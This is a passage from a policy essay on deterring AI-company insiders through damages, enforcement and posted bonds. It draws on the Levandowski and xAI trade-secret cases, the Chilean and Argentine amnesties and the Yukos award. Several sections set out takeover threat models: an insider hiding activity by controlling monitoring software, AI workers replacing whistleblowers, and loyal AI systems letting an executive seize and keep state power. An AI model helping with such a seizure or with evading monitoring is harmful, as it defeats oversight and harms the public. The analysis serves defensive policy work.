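The largest asset Levandowski wanted to keep from creditors was a Roth IRA, a retirement account in which investments can grow tax-free. It held nearly $17.2 million, although he could have contributed at most about $5,500 a year. According to Uber, he had paid $4,326 for 4,326,000 units of Otto Trucking, one of his own companies, and the units were worth millions after Uber bought the company. Without the account, his exempt assets would have totaled about $490,000.

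In the criminal case, Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets, out of 33 original charges. Judge William Alsup called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" and in August 2020 sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began his sentence. He still owed Google $179 million, as Tech Brew's *Self-driving Engineer Anthony Levandowski Receives Presidential Pardon* noted.

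Levandowski, Uber and Google settled on 10 February 2022, four days before a trial on the indemnity was due to begin, and the judge approved Levandowski's bankruptcy plan in April. The parties blacked out the amount Uber paid Google on his behalf in the public copy of their *Settlement Agreement* (2022). The Star's *Uber settles Waymo litigation in saga that Drew in Thiel, Trump* (2022) reported, from court records, that it was a "substantial portion" of the $120 million bonus.

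| Who paid or agreed to pay | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Google | About $244 million (2018) | Settle Waymo's suit against Uber |
| Uber | Google | $9.7 million (2020) | Ron's settlement |
| Uber | Google | Undisclosed (2022) | Levandowski's debt to Google |
| Uber | Levandowski's bankruptcy estate | $2 million (2022) | Pay creditors under the plan |
| Levandowski's estate, backed by his personal promise | Google | $25 million to $30 million | Levandowski's debt to Google |
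| Levandowski (ordered at sentencing, before the pardon) | Waymo | Nearly $756,500 | Restitution |
| Levandowski (ordered at sentencing, before the pardon) | US government | $95,000 | Fine |

Levandowski's own share was at most 17 per cent of the judgment, and probably between 25 and 60 per cent of the assets he had listed. The charitable trust gave back the $7 million, which went towards the bankruptcy plan. He kept the Roth IRA, but Google could take it if he did not pay what he had promised. Even then he would keep $1 million of it, plus another $1 million for every $10 million Google received from the account or from the trust selling his other assets.

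Google and Uber had argued that bankruptcy could not discharge Levandowski's debts to them, but they settled before the judge ruled. Levandowski personally promised that Google would receive its $25 million to $30 million, and agreed that bankruptcy would not cancel that promise. Otherwise, he could keep what he earned afterwards. The threat that his debts might survive bankruptcy seems to have helped Google get better terms, but not collect the full judgment from him.

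Uber's payment may also have left him with a large tax bill. In January 2025, Judge Blumenstiel ruled that the payment had satisfied a debt he owed and so counted as his taxable income, as Bloomberg Law's *Uber Payment in Engineer Bankruptcy Carries Tax Bill, Judge Says* (2025) reported. If Uber paid $60 million, for example, a combined federal and state rate of 50 per cent would produce a bill of about $30 million before deductions, equal to the maximum he had agreed to pay Google.

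Levandowski received $126.5 million from Google and promised to return $30 million, but his profit was less than the difference of nearly $100 million because he would have owed tax on the original payments and he spent years paying lawyers. Still, someone deciding whether to leave with an employer's files might conclude from this case that he would pay perhaps $30 million of a $179 million penalty himself, with a fair chance that his new employer would cover much of the rest.

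### xAI and Li

Xuechen Li, the former xAI engineer, has much less money to lose if the share sales that xAI describes made up most of his wealth. The company says he received more than $4.7 million on 23 July 2025 and another $2.2 million on 25 July, the day he allegedly copied its files. xAI had arranged the second sale at his request to retain him.

Tax on the sales could easily take 40 per cent of the money, leaving about $4 million. Legal fees would reduce it further. According to xAI, Li had hired both criminal and employment lawyers within days of its first demand. A defendant normally pays his lawyers during the case, so the money spent on them is gone before a successful claimant can collect anything.

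The risk of criminal charges makes a long and expensive defence more likely. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's commentary on the case, describes court filings in which Li said the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. Agents took phones, computers and bank receipts, and the authorities told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation.

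In the civil case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in September 2025 that xAI's evidence was strong enough for a temporary restraining order. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer had already conceded that the court would issue one. The provisional ruling did not decide whether Li was liable or whether the files could save a competitor billions of dollars, as xAI alleges. The order also did not freeze the proceeds of his share sales.

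The order also made it harder for xAI to hold a richer defendant, OpenAI, liable. OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer, so he never started work there. Beck Reed Riden explain that this left xAI with no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI in February 2026, but observed that xAI "may state misappropriation claims against a couple of its former employees", as heise online's *No plausible claim* reported.

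In June she dismissed a revised version with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claims again. She concluded that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any of its secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The suit against Li was still pending at the time. Unless xAI wins an appeal against OpenAI, any damages for the files Li allegedly took will probably have to come from Li.

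### How much different insiders could pay

Li's share sales and Levandowski's settlement give rough figures for what can be collected from an engineer and a senior researcher. Some researchers may have much more than Levandowski had. In 2025, The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* mentioned nine-figure pay offers spread over several years. But a researcher who accepts $100 million over four years won't have all of it after the first year, and an employer can usually stop paying someone it has caught stealing.

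The founder in the table is hypothetical. He owns 1 per cent of a company valued at $500 billion, which is plausible for a leading AI company in 2026. His shares are therefore worth $5 billion on paper, and I assume that tax and the discount on a forced sale take half of this. The last row shows the same founder after his act has cut the value of the shares by 90 per cent.

| Insider | Wealth on paper | Plausible y | Basis | Share of a $1 billion loss | Share of a $1 trillion loss |
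|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $7 million | $4 million | Share sales alleged by xAI, less 40 per cent tax | 0.4 per cent | 0.0004 per cent |
| Senior researcher | $100 million | $30 million | Pay offers in The San Francisco Standard; Levandowski's settlement | 3 per cent | 0.003 per cent |
| Founder, company unharmed | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Assumed 1 per cent stake | All of it | 0.25 per cent |
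| Founder, shares down 90 per cent | $500 million | $250 million | Same stake after the fall | 25 per cent | 0.025 per cent |

Whether the founder is judgment-proof against a $1 billion loss depends mostly on who suffers it. He can pay in full if he harms strangers and the company keeps its value, but only a quarter if he ruins the company. Even the richest founder in the table could cover a $1 trillion loss only if the estimates were too low by a factor of 400.

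With an 80 per cent chance of enforcement, the maximum expected penalty is $3.2 million for the engineer, $24 million for the researcher, and between $200 million and $2 billion for the founder, depending on what happens to the shares. An indemnity from a new employer could reduce any of these figures to zero.

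## When the wrongdoer is beyond the courts' reach

A founder with $2.5 billion in seizable assets can afford a $1 billion judgment, but he will pay it only if a court can force him to. If he has used his company's AI to take control of the government, he may be richer than ever and still pay nothing.

### Unable to pay, or impossible to reach

Economists at first treated escaping a lawsuit and being unable to pay the award as one problem. Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) used "disappearing defendant" for both. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) separated them, defining a defendant as disappearing if nobody brings him to court and as judgment-proof if he does not pay the full award. A defendant can disappear without hiding if the victim knows who did it but cannot prove it, misses the deadline for suing, or decides that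 the claim is not worth the legal fees.

A defendant who might disappear expects to pay a fraction of the harm, q × L, which rises with the harm, whereas a judgment-proof defendant's payment stops rising once the harm exceeds his wealth.

The difference has no effect on precautions that only make an accident less likely. The engineer who guards a model's weights, for example, could cause $10 billion of harm through a leak. If he has $100 million and enforcement is certain, he takes $2.3 million worth of care. He would take the same care if he could pay the full $10 billion but had only a 1 per cent chance of having to, because his expected payment after a leak is $100 million either way. If he has $100 million and the chance of enforcement is 50 per cent, his expected payment falls to $50 million and he takes $1.6 million worth of care.

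The difference does affect precautions that limit the size of the harm. In the earlier example, an engineer can divide up data to limit the harm from a break-in. If he were very rich but had only a 6 per cent chance of having to pay, he would divide the data, because this would cut his expected cost from $600,000 to $512,000. If he were certain to be liable but had only $60 million, which is 6 per cent of the possible $1 billion of harm, he would not, because the precaution becomes worthwhile only when he has $70 million.

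Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also found that negligence rules lose their usual advantage over strict liability when defendants may disappear. A careless defendant can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened even with proper care. When the model includes this defence, a defendant who may never face a court has no more reason to be careful under negligence than under strict liability.

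In these models, the chance of enforcement does not depend on how well the wrong turned out for the wrongdoer. That is reasonable for most torts, but it is a poor description of a seizure of power, where the chance of enforcement is high if the attempt fails and may be close to zero if it succeeds.

### What enforcement requires

Enforcement takes several steps, and q is the chance that all of them succeed. If there are six steps and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, q is only 53 per cent.

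Someone first has to detect the act. At an AI company, this depends on security staff, colleagues and the logs they review. An insider who controls the monitoring software could hide his activity from these people. An insider who uses AI to do the work also needs fewer colleagues who might notice it. Forethought gives the example of a small group developing autonomous weapons without human workers who could blow the whistle.

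The claimant then needs evidence, and may need the cooperation of whoever holds the files, devices and passwords to get it. xAI's dispute with Xuechen Li over a single password shows how one person can delay this. An executive with a capable AI system might delete records or forge plausible ones. Both would be much harder if an outside firm kept log copies that no executive could alter.

A court also needs jurisdiction, meaning legal authority over the defendant or his property. If he is abroad, another country's courts have to help. Political office can take him out of a court's jurisdiction even if he never interferes with the court. Foreign courts generally treat a sitting head of state as immune. In the United States, *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) gives presidents absolute immunity from damages for their official acts, although under *Clinton v. Jones* (1997) people can sue a president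 over private conduct from before he took office.

A single judge can issue an injunction within days, but its effect depends on other people obeying it. Much of an injunction's force against a company comes from employees and suppliers who know about it and do not want to risk being held in contempt themselves. The threat of contempt would not deter an AI workforce that obeyed one executive.

A final judgment takes much longer. Google needed almost three and a half years to get one against Anthony Levandowski. An attempt to take power with AI could succeed or fail in a fraction of that time.

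To seize assets, a court relies on banks, property registries and, if the defendant resists, armed officers. The US marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Department of Justice, which answers to the president. A person who controlled the presidency and had replaced officials with AI systems loyal to him could leave a court with nobody to carry out its orders.

The 53 per cent figure assumes that the steps fail independently. That is roughly true after a theft, and a thief who covers his tracks well still faces ordinary courts if someone finds him. But after a successful coup, jurisdiction, injunctions, judgments and seizure could fail together, because they rely on the state that the wrongdoer now controls.

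### When success ends liability

Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability s and success puts the insider beyond the courts for good. He gains G if he succeeds. If he fails, he faces the usual ceiling on damages. An insider who cares only about his average outcome will go ahead when

sG > (1 − s) × q × min(D, y).

Suppose G is $10 billion, creditors could take $50 million from the insider, the judgment is at least that large, and enforcement after a failure is certain. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 0.5 per cent, or 1 in 200.

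Courts might still reach an insider who has succeeded. If they do so with probability r, stripping him of the gain and taking his original wealth as well, then with certain enforcement after failure the condition becomes

s(1 − r) > y / (G + y).

The left side is the chance that he both succeeds and escapes the courts. For the insider with $50 million, this chance has to exceed 0.5 per cent. He therefore needs about a 5 per cent chance of success if courts reach nine out of ten insiders who succeed, and about a 50 per cent chance if they reach 99 out of 100.

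The next table applies the condition to rough estimates of what creditors could take from different insiders, keeping the gain at $10 billion for each.

| Insider | Collectible wealth | Break-even chance of success if courts cannot reach a winner | Break-even chance if courts reach nine winners in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $4 million | 0.04 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| Senior researcher | $30 million | 0.3 per cent | 3 per cent |
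| Founder, shares down 90 per cent | $250 million | 2.4 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Founder, company unharmed | $2.5 billion | 20 per cent | Not worthwhile even if success is certain |

In this table, damages deter the richest founder most because he has the most to lose. But he is also the insider most likely to have a real chance of success, and control of a state would probably be worth more than $10 billion to him. If it were worth $100 billion, his break-even chance of success would fall from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

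Prison can deter an insider much more than damages can. If he has $50 million, values avoiding a long sentence at $1 billion, and is certain to be convicted after a failed attempt, the threat of prison raises the chance of success he needs to break even from 0.5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. No private penalty could raise it that far for someone of his means. But prison, damages and state fines all depend on police and courts, so none of them can be enforced against an insider who wins and keeps control of the state.

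The model also treats the attempt as a single decision. In practice an insider might take a first illegal step, learn that investigators have found it, and then decide whether to stop. If that step has already put everything he owns at risk, even a tiny chance of success makes it worth carrying on. A longer prison sentence for going further would give him a reason to stop. So would a believable offer of leniency if he gives up early. A company could include such an offer in a settlement, but prosecutors would not be bound to honour it.

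### Tullock's model of revolution

The same comparison appears in an older theory of why people rebel. *The paradox of revolution* (Tullock, 1971) starts from the fact that a better government benefits everyone, including people who took no part in the revolt. One more rebel usually makes almost no difference to the result. Tullock concluded that "the discounted value of the rewards and punishment is the crucial factor" (quoted in Tännsjö, 2007, *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*).

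A rebel can receive a reward, such as a post in the new government, only if the revolt wins, and the old government can punish him only if it survives. Tullock also included the danger of injury and the excitement of taking part. Leaving those aside, a self-interested person joins if the chance of success, s, times the reward exceeds the chance of failure, (1 − s), times the punishment. Apolte (2015) formalizes this condition in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, adding a term for how cautious each person is. The AI insider's condition is the same, except that limited wealth and imperfect enforcement reduce the punishment.

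Tullock's theory also explains why coups are more common than popular uprisings. *Revolutions and rational choice* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2024) sets out a simplified version in which an ordinary citizen's incentive to join an uprising is p₂V − E(C), where V is what a new government is worth to him, p₂ is the chance that his joining decides the result, and E(C) is the expected cost of taking part. If a new government is worth $100,000 to him and he has a one in a million chance of making the difference, p₂V is ten cents.

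A general or a minister can make a much larger difference and expect a much larger personal reward. Apolte reports that Tullock therefore expected threats to a dictator to come almost entirely from the people around him. An AI insider with sole control of a powerful system would be in a similar position, though he might need far fewer allies than a general. If he had a 1 per cent chance of winning $10 billion, the attempt would be worth $100 million to him before subtracting any punishment.

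Tännsjö objects that the theory fails when rebels care about other people. If millions would benefit from a revolution, a one in a million chance of making the difference can be worth a serious personal risk. His argument is about oppressed populations, but the same reasoning applies to a chief executive who sincerely believes that only he can bring a country safely through the arrival of advanced AI. He would count everyone he expects to save as part of G, and no penalty limited to his own property could come close to matching it.

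Courtois and colleagues also note that some revolutionaries do not seem to have sought personal reward. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the revolution, yet he was in power before the end of the year. Someone like that might go ahead despite a very low chance of success, and the threat of damages would barely affect his decision.

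### Amnesties that rulers gave themselves

Chile and Argentina provide some evidence on r, the chance that courts can later reach someone who succeeded. Military governments in both countries passed amnesties covering their own crimes.

General Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in a coup in September 1973. In April 1978 his government decreed an amnesty for crimes committed between the coup and 10 March 1978, the period of its worst killings. The decree excluded the 1976 car bombing in Washington that killed Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador. The US government was pressing for a prosecution in that case. Because the amnesty did not cover the murder, Manuel Contreras, the former head of the secret police, went to prison in the 1990s.

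For the crimes it did cover, the amnesty largely held for twenty years. In the late 1990s, Chilean judges increasingly reasoned that if nobody had found a kidnapped person's body, the kidnapping had continued past March 1978 and the amnesty did not apply. In 2006, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in *Almonacid Arellano v. Chile* that the decree could not block prosecutions for crimes against humanity. Courts went on to convict many of the regime's agents.

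Pinochet himself was never convicted. He gave up the presidency in 1990 but commanded the army until 1998. British police arrested him in London that October on a Spanish warrant, and the House of Lords ruled that a former head of state could be extradited on some torture charges. The British government sent him home in 2000 because of his health, and he died in 2006 with cases against him still open. In 2018, 45 years after the coup, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the confiscation of about $1.6 million of his assets.

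Argentina's military government decreed its amnesty in September 1983, when it had lost the Falklands War in June 1982 and was about to hand over power to civilians. The new Congress annulled the amnesty that December. In 1985 a court convicted five former junta members and sentenced two of them, Jorge Videla and Emilio Massera, to life in prison.

After the convictions, the army was still powerful enough to threaten the elected government, which passed laws in 1986 and 1987 limiting further prosecutions. President Carlos Menem later pardoned the junta leaders. Congress annulled the two laws in 2003, the Supreme Court struck them down in 2005, and Videla died in prison in 2013.

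These cases show that success does not always end liability permanently, but they give much less support to a figure like nine in ten. Courts in both countries could act only because the rulers had already lost power, through a referendum in Chile and a military defeat in Argentina. How fast the courts acted depended on how much power the army still had.

These cases also took so long that it is hard to say they stripped anyone of the gain. Pinochet ruled for more than sixteen years, and a court can't take those years back. If an insider discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, a penalty twenty years from now is worth only 38 per cent of the same penalty today.

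An insider who took power with AI could be harder to remove than either government. Forethought suggests that a coup leader could replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems and might stay in power indefinitely. In that case, no army split, lost election or handover would give a court the chance to act.

### The Yukos award

The Yukos case shows that a large judgment can achieve little even against a wealthy defendant. Russia broke up Yukos, once its largest private oil company, in the 2000s. In July 2014 arbitrators in The Hague ordered Russia to pay three former Yukos shareholders just over $50 billion, which Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* describes as the largest award ever made in investment treaty arbitration.

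With interest and penalties, the claim had grown to more than $65 billion by March 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026). The shareholders had recovered about $1.9 million, or around three cents for every $1,000 owed, mostly by selling vodka trademarks.

Much of the delay came from litigation over whether the award was valid. English proceedings stopped for eight years while Russia challenged the award in the Netherlands, according to WilmerHale's *Investor State Award Enforced Despite Bribery Allegation* (2026). The Dutch Supreme Court rejected that challenge in October 2025. In March 2026 an English judge, Mr Justice Bright, dismissed Russia's objections to enforcing the main award, including claims that the original owners had paid bribes to acquire the company. He wrote that "sinners, no less than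 … saints" could rely on the rules for enforcing awards. Russia did block about $50 million in legal costs.

The shareholders still have to find property that a court will let them take. They had obtained seizures in Belgium and France, but courts lifted most of them because the property belonged to organisations that Russia controlled rather than to the state itself, according to Kommersant's *Суд ЕС запретил бывшим акционерам ЮКОСа вступить в спор ЦБ РФ и Евросовета*. In London they are pursuing land that Russia owns in Kensington. Creditors can generally seize property that a state uses commercially, but not property it uses for public purposes. Russia argued on 30 November 2026 that the land was immune because British sanctions had prevented it from developing the site commercially, according to Beaver (2026), *Russia's London Land Targeted In $66B Yukos Award Fight*.

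The obvious target is the €210 billion of Russian reserves that the European Union has frozen since the invasion of Ukraine, more than three times the claim. Most of it sits at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. A Brussels court refused in March 2026 to let the shareholders seize assets there, and their appeal was pending in October, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026). An EU court also refused to let them join the Russian central bank's lawsuit over the freeze.

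That November, a federal court in Washington paused the American enforcement case and told the shareholders that they "face the same hardship, with or without a stay" (Dreid 2026, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*). In October, the English Court of Appeal had at least made Russia put up nearly £1 million as security while it appealed, because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Simson 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). The court had some leverage because Russia wanted it to hear the appeal.

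The frozen reserves show that a penalty can hurt the wrongdoer without compensating anyone. Russia cannot use that €210 billion, but governments froze it because of a war, not because a court had awarded damages to shareholders. Other governments may be able to do far more than any private claimant against a defendant who controls a state.

A company insider is much less able to resist a court than Russia or a military government, because he has no immunity as an employee, no embassy land and no army. If he steals model weights and stays in California, the Yukos case has almost no bearing on him. It becomes relevant if he moves to a country that refuses to enforce American judgments, or sells the weights to a foreign state whose property is immune. It is most relevant if he ends up running a state himself.

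### Stopping an insider before he succeeds

Courts can reach the insider until his attempt succeeds, because he has a home, keeps his money in a bank or an investment account, and probably needs computers that someone else owns. Legal action at this stage can reduce s, his chance of success, which may do more good than raising a penalty he expects to escape. If s is 5 per cent and the break-even figure is 0.5 per cent, damages would deter him only if early action stopped at least nine out of ten attempts that would otherwise succeed.

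US trade-secret law gives companies fairly strong tools for this. Besides temporary orders like the one against Li, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a federal judge order the seizure of property, without warning the defendant, to stop a secret from spreading.

Judges can use that power only in "extraordinary circumstances". The company must show, among other things, that the defendant would probably evade an ordinary injunction, and that he would destroy, move or hide the material if warned. It must also put up security in case the seizure proves wrongful. The court must hold a hearing within seven days. Law enforcement officers carry out the seizure, and the company cannot take part. In *Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka* (2016), one of the first cases under the Act, a New York court used the power against a former employee who had ignored an earlier order.

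Seizure works well if the stolen files are on a laptop in the thief's flat, but much less well if he has already sent an encrypted copy abroad. Even then, a copy of a frontier model is of limited use without many chips, and a thief who rents them depends on a cloud provider. The provider can close his account under its own terms of service, without a court order, if someone tells it what he is running. Banks are more cautious about blocking a customer's money without a court order, and such orders are hard to get for an ordinary damages claim.

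All of this depends on finding out in time. In Li's case, by xAI's account, 39 days passed between the copying of the files and the first court order. That is fast for a lawsuit, but would be long enough to copy a model's weights many times and perhaps sell them.

Trade-secret law also works poorly against a chief executive who misuses models he is authorised to use and who directs the company's lawyers. The board can take control of the lawyers away from him, but shareholders who want to sue in the company's name usually must first ask the board or show that asking would be pointless.

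Even a board that acts quickly may fail to remove a chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute did not involve a catastrophic act, and the employees were free to take his side, but it suggests that a board's legal power to remove a chief executive has little effect unless the people who run the company's systems cooperate.

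## Bonds posted in advance

A bond is money, or a third party's guarantee, that a new employee of an AI company puts up before he gets access to its models and loses if he breaks a stated rule. The company can demand a bond because the employee wants that access. The English Court of Appeal had similar leverage in the Yukos case because Russia wanted its appeal heard, so the court did not have to search for Russian property to get its security.

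A deposit spares the employer most of the work of collecting. The engineer cannot spend the money during a lawsuit, give it to relatives or move it into a Nevada trust, and it stays behind if he leaves the country. A valid claim on the deposit generally survives his bankruptcy, although the employer may need the judge's permission before taking the money.

Even with a bond, someone still has to detect the breach, prove it and obtain a ruling, which limits the improvement in deterrence. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, all three succeed 73 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the six steps of an ordinary judgment. For an engineer with $4 million that creditors could take, the highest expected penalty would rise from $2.1 million to $2.9 million, but only if he deposited the full $4 million. He might be able to post a little more by selling or mortgaging a home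 that creditors could not have taken.

### How large the bond must be

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed deterring officials from taking bribes by paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose money if dismissed. The government can recoup the expense by charging each official an entrance fee, which works as a bond. He receives the interest each year as extra salary and gets the capital back as a pension if he stays honest until he retires. On a $10 million bond at 5 per cent, he would receive $500,000 a year and $10 million at retirement. The final payment matters because an official about to retire has no future salary to lose.

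The bond needed to deter the act, B, depends on the insider's gain from it, G, and on q, which here is the chance that the employer catches him and takes the bond. If he keeps the gain when caught, the act brings him G and costs him qB on average, so the bond must be at least G/q. If he loses the gain when caught, he enjoys it only with probability 1 − q, so the bond must be at least (1 − q)G/q. Both results assume that he cares only about his average outcome.

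The table gives the smallest sufficient bond for a theft worth $10 million to the thief.

| Chance of losing the bond | Bond if he keeps the gain | Bond if he loses the gain too |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $100 million | $90 million |
| 50 per cent | $20 million | $10 million |
| 80 per cent | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 95 per cent | $10.5 million | $530,000 |
| 99 per cent | $10.1 million | $101,000 |

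Good detection makes a bond affordable only if the employer can also recover the gain. With a 95 per cent chance of detection, an engineer with $4 million could post enough to deter a theft whose proceeds would sit in an American bank account, but far too little if the employer could not recover the proceeds. When detection is poor, being able to recover the gain does little to make the bond affordable.

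If the act is worth $10 billion, every figure in the table is a thousand times larger. At a 50 per cent chance of enforcement, the bond would have to be $20 billion, or $10 billion if the insider also lost the gain, and no employee could post either sum.

### Deposits, sureties and fidelity bonds

An insider funds a cash deposit from his own wealth, whereas a surety bond is backed by a guarantor, often an insurance company, which pays the employer if the insider breaks the rule and then pursues him for the money. An engineer with $4 million could in principle pay a yearly premium for a $20 million surety bond. If the employer caught him stealing, it would receive $20 million, but the guarantor could recover no more than his $4 million. The employer is better compensated, but the engineer risks about as much as he would have without the bond.

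A surety bond can still affect who gets access, because the guarantor does not want to lose $16 million. It might investigate applicants, charge risky ones more, refuse some, or require collateral. If it requires collateral for the full amount, the engineer again needs $20 million of his own.

A fidelity bond is insurance that an employer buys against dishonest staff. The insider puts up no money of his own, so the bond deters him only if the insurer is better than the employer at suing him or makes the employer tighten its controls. The policy usually stops covering an employee once the employer learns that he has acted dishonestly, which discourages employers from keeping staff they know to be dishonest.

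US pension law requires fidelity bonds for most people who handle a pension plan's money, to protect the plan against losses from fraud or dishonesty (ERISA Advisory Council 2018). Each person's bond must be at least 10 per cent of the amount they handle, with a minimum of $1,000 and a maximum of $500,000 per plan, or $1 million if the plan holds the employer's own securities (Department of Labor 2008). Someone who handles $5 million reaches the usual maximum, and for someone who handles $5 billion, that maximum covers only 0.01 per cent of the money. A similar cap on bonds for AI insiders would leave a company whose model weights cost billions with almost no protection.

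### Who holds the money and what forfeits it

The employer is a poor choice of holder, since it could keep the money on a pretext. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) discuss the usual remedy, which is to send forfeited money to someone else, as baseball teams do when they fine players and give the proceeds to charity. The researchers argue that this does not solve the problem, because an employer that cannot keep a worker's bond can still threaten to have it forfeited unless he works harder or accepts lower pay. They ask whether readers would trust them with $10,000 that they could give away but not keep.

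An AI company that held a large deposit from each researcher could threaten to keep the money if they reported a safety problem. OpenAI once had similar power over departing employees, because its exit documents allowed it to cancel their vested equity if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. When this became public in May 2024, OpenAI said it had never used the power, and it dropped the terms.

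An independent bank or trustee should therefore hold the money, and an arbitrator whom both sides accept should decide whether the employee forfeits it. The employer could put up a matching sum that goes to the employee if the arbitrator finds that the accusation was made up. This would make false accusations expensive for the employer, though an employee threatened with one may still give in rather than spend a year in arbitration.

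The triggering event should be something a log can record, such as copying weights to an unapproved device. "Harming the company's interests" would be too vague. A trigger based on the breach lets the trustee act before anyone has suffered harm, though a court may then strike down a large forfeiture as a penalty. Dickens and colleagues suggest making the forfeited share depend on how serious the misconduct is. An insider who has copied one document would then still lose most of his bond if he took the weights.

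Logs are less useful against an executive who can order staff to switch them off. His agreement could instead have the trustee return the bond only if an outside auditor certifies that the logs are complete, so he would lose the bond if he destroyed the evidence. This would give the auditor considerable power over him, which he might reasonably refuse to accept.

Even a process run in good faith will sometimes forfeit an innocent employee's bond. If a company holds bonds from 3,000 people and wrongly forfeits one in a thousand each year, three people lose their money annually. With a $10 million bond, the average cost is $10,000 per employee per year. Most people would want considerably more than $10,000 in extra pay to accept even a small chance of losing everything they own.

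### Why employers seldom ask

Dickens and colleagues model an ordinary workplace where a worker can do his job or shirk, and shirking is worth one unit to him. The firm catches some shirkers without spending anything on monitoring, and can catch more by spending. Its cheapest policy is to spend nothing on monitoring, pay the ordinary wage and take a bond of at least 1/q, where q is the chance of catching a shirker without that spending. This is the G/q formula with G equal to one, because a worker caught sleeping on the job has already had the benefit of the sleep.

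In practice, up-front bonds were rare, and firms paid for monitoring instead. About 7 per cent of American workers in private non-farm jobs were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, and businesses spent around $12 billion a year on security.

Lack of cash probably rules out a $10 million bond for most engineers, but it doesn't fully explain why bonds are rare. Dickens and colleagues point out that firms could at least ask for a bond that workers can afford, and most do not. They also doubt that workers' fear of dishonest employers explains much. If it did, large firms with good reputations could take bigger bonds and pay lower wages, but they pay higher wages. The law against contract penalties is a more likely explanation, though they found surprisingly few court cases about such clauses in employment, which suggests that employers were not trying to exceed what the law allows.

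Dickens and colleagues think the most important explanation is morale. A firm that asks for a bond shows honest employees that it does not trust them, and they may work less hard. Managers may also refuse to enforce a punishment that seems out of proportion. The evidence is mainly personnel textbooks, surveys about fairness and everyday observation, so this is a plausible judgement rather than a measured effect. It probably applies strongly to AI researchers, who can choose between several rich employers, so the first company to demand a deposit would lose recruits to the others.

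A company could fund the bond itself instead of asking a researcher to put up his savings. It might add $1 million to his pay package and have a trustee hold it until two years after he leaves. This is close to Becker and Stigler's scheme, with the extra pay covering the entrance fee. Unvested shares already work as a bond of this kind.

### Limits in California

Much of the frontier AI industry is in California, whose Labor Code restricts cash bonds. An employer can take one only if it entrusts the employee with property of equivalent value or regularly advances the employee goods to sell or deliver. The money must go into a separate savings account, and both the employer and the employee must sign for withdrawals. The employer can use the money only to settle accounts with the employee or return it. If the employer requires a surety bond instead, the employer must pay for it.

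Model weights are valuable, so a company could argue that it has entrusted an engineer with property worth far more than his deposit. But the rules seem to be written for shopkeepers and delivery drivers, and a court might not accept weights on a server as property in his hands. The two-signature rule protects the engineer from a false claim, but he can also refuse to sign and force the company to go to court for the money, which removes some of the advantage of holding it in advance.

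A newer law, AB 692, restricts contracts that make workers pay when they leave. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it covers agreements made from 1 January 2026. Morgan Lewis (2025), another law firm, says it targets "exit fees" and "stay or pay" clauses. The ban also covers penalties and fees triggered by the end of employment and makes the forbidden terms void, according to Mondaq. Workers can sue over them, as Fisher Phillips noted when the bill passed.

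AB 692 applies to debts that fall due because employment ends, so the wording of a security bond matters. A clause under which an engineer owes $1 million for copying weights, whether he stays or leaves, may fall outside the law. If the money instead falls due when the company dismisses him for copying them, the clause looks much more like the kind the law prohibits.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Drafting Repayment Agreements Under California's AB 692* (2026) warns employers to review signing bonuses, relocation advances and tuition schemes. Under special rules for signing bonuses, the law still lets an employer reclaim one from someone who resigns or whom it dismisses for misconduct, but only in proportion to the time left in an agreed period of at most two years, and without interest. An engineer who steals files after 18 months of a two-year period would have to repay only a quarter of the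 bonus. A company would probably do better to hold back pay the engineer has not yet earned than to reclaim money he has already received.

### Bonds for Texas oil wells

The best evidence that bonds change behaviour comes from firms. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas law that made every oil and gas producer post a bond. Producers have to plug wells with cement when they stop using them, because unplugged wells may pollute groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars per well, and a small company could avoid the expense by going out of business. Texas also failed to collect about two thirds of the penalties it imposed in 2001 and 2002, most often because the company had no assets left.

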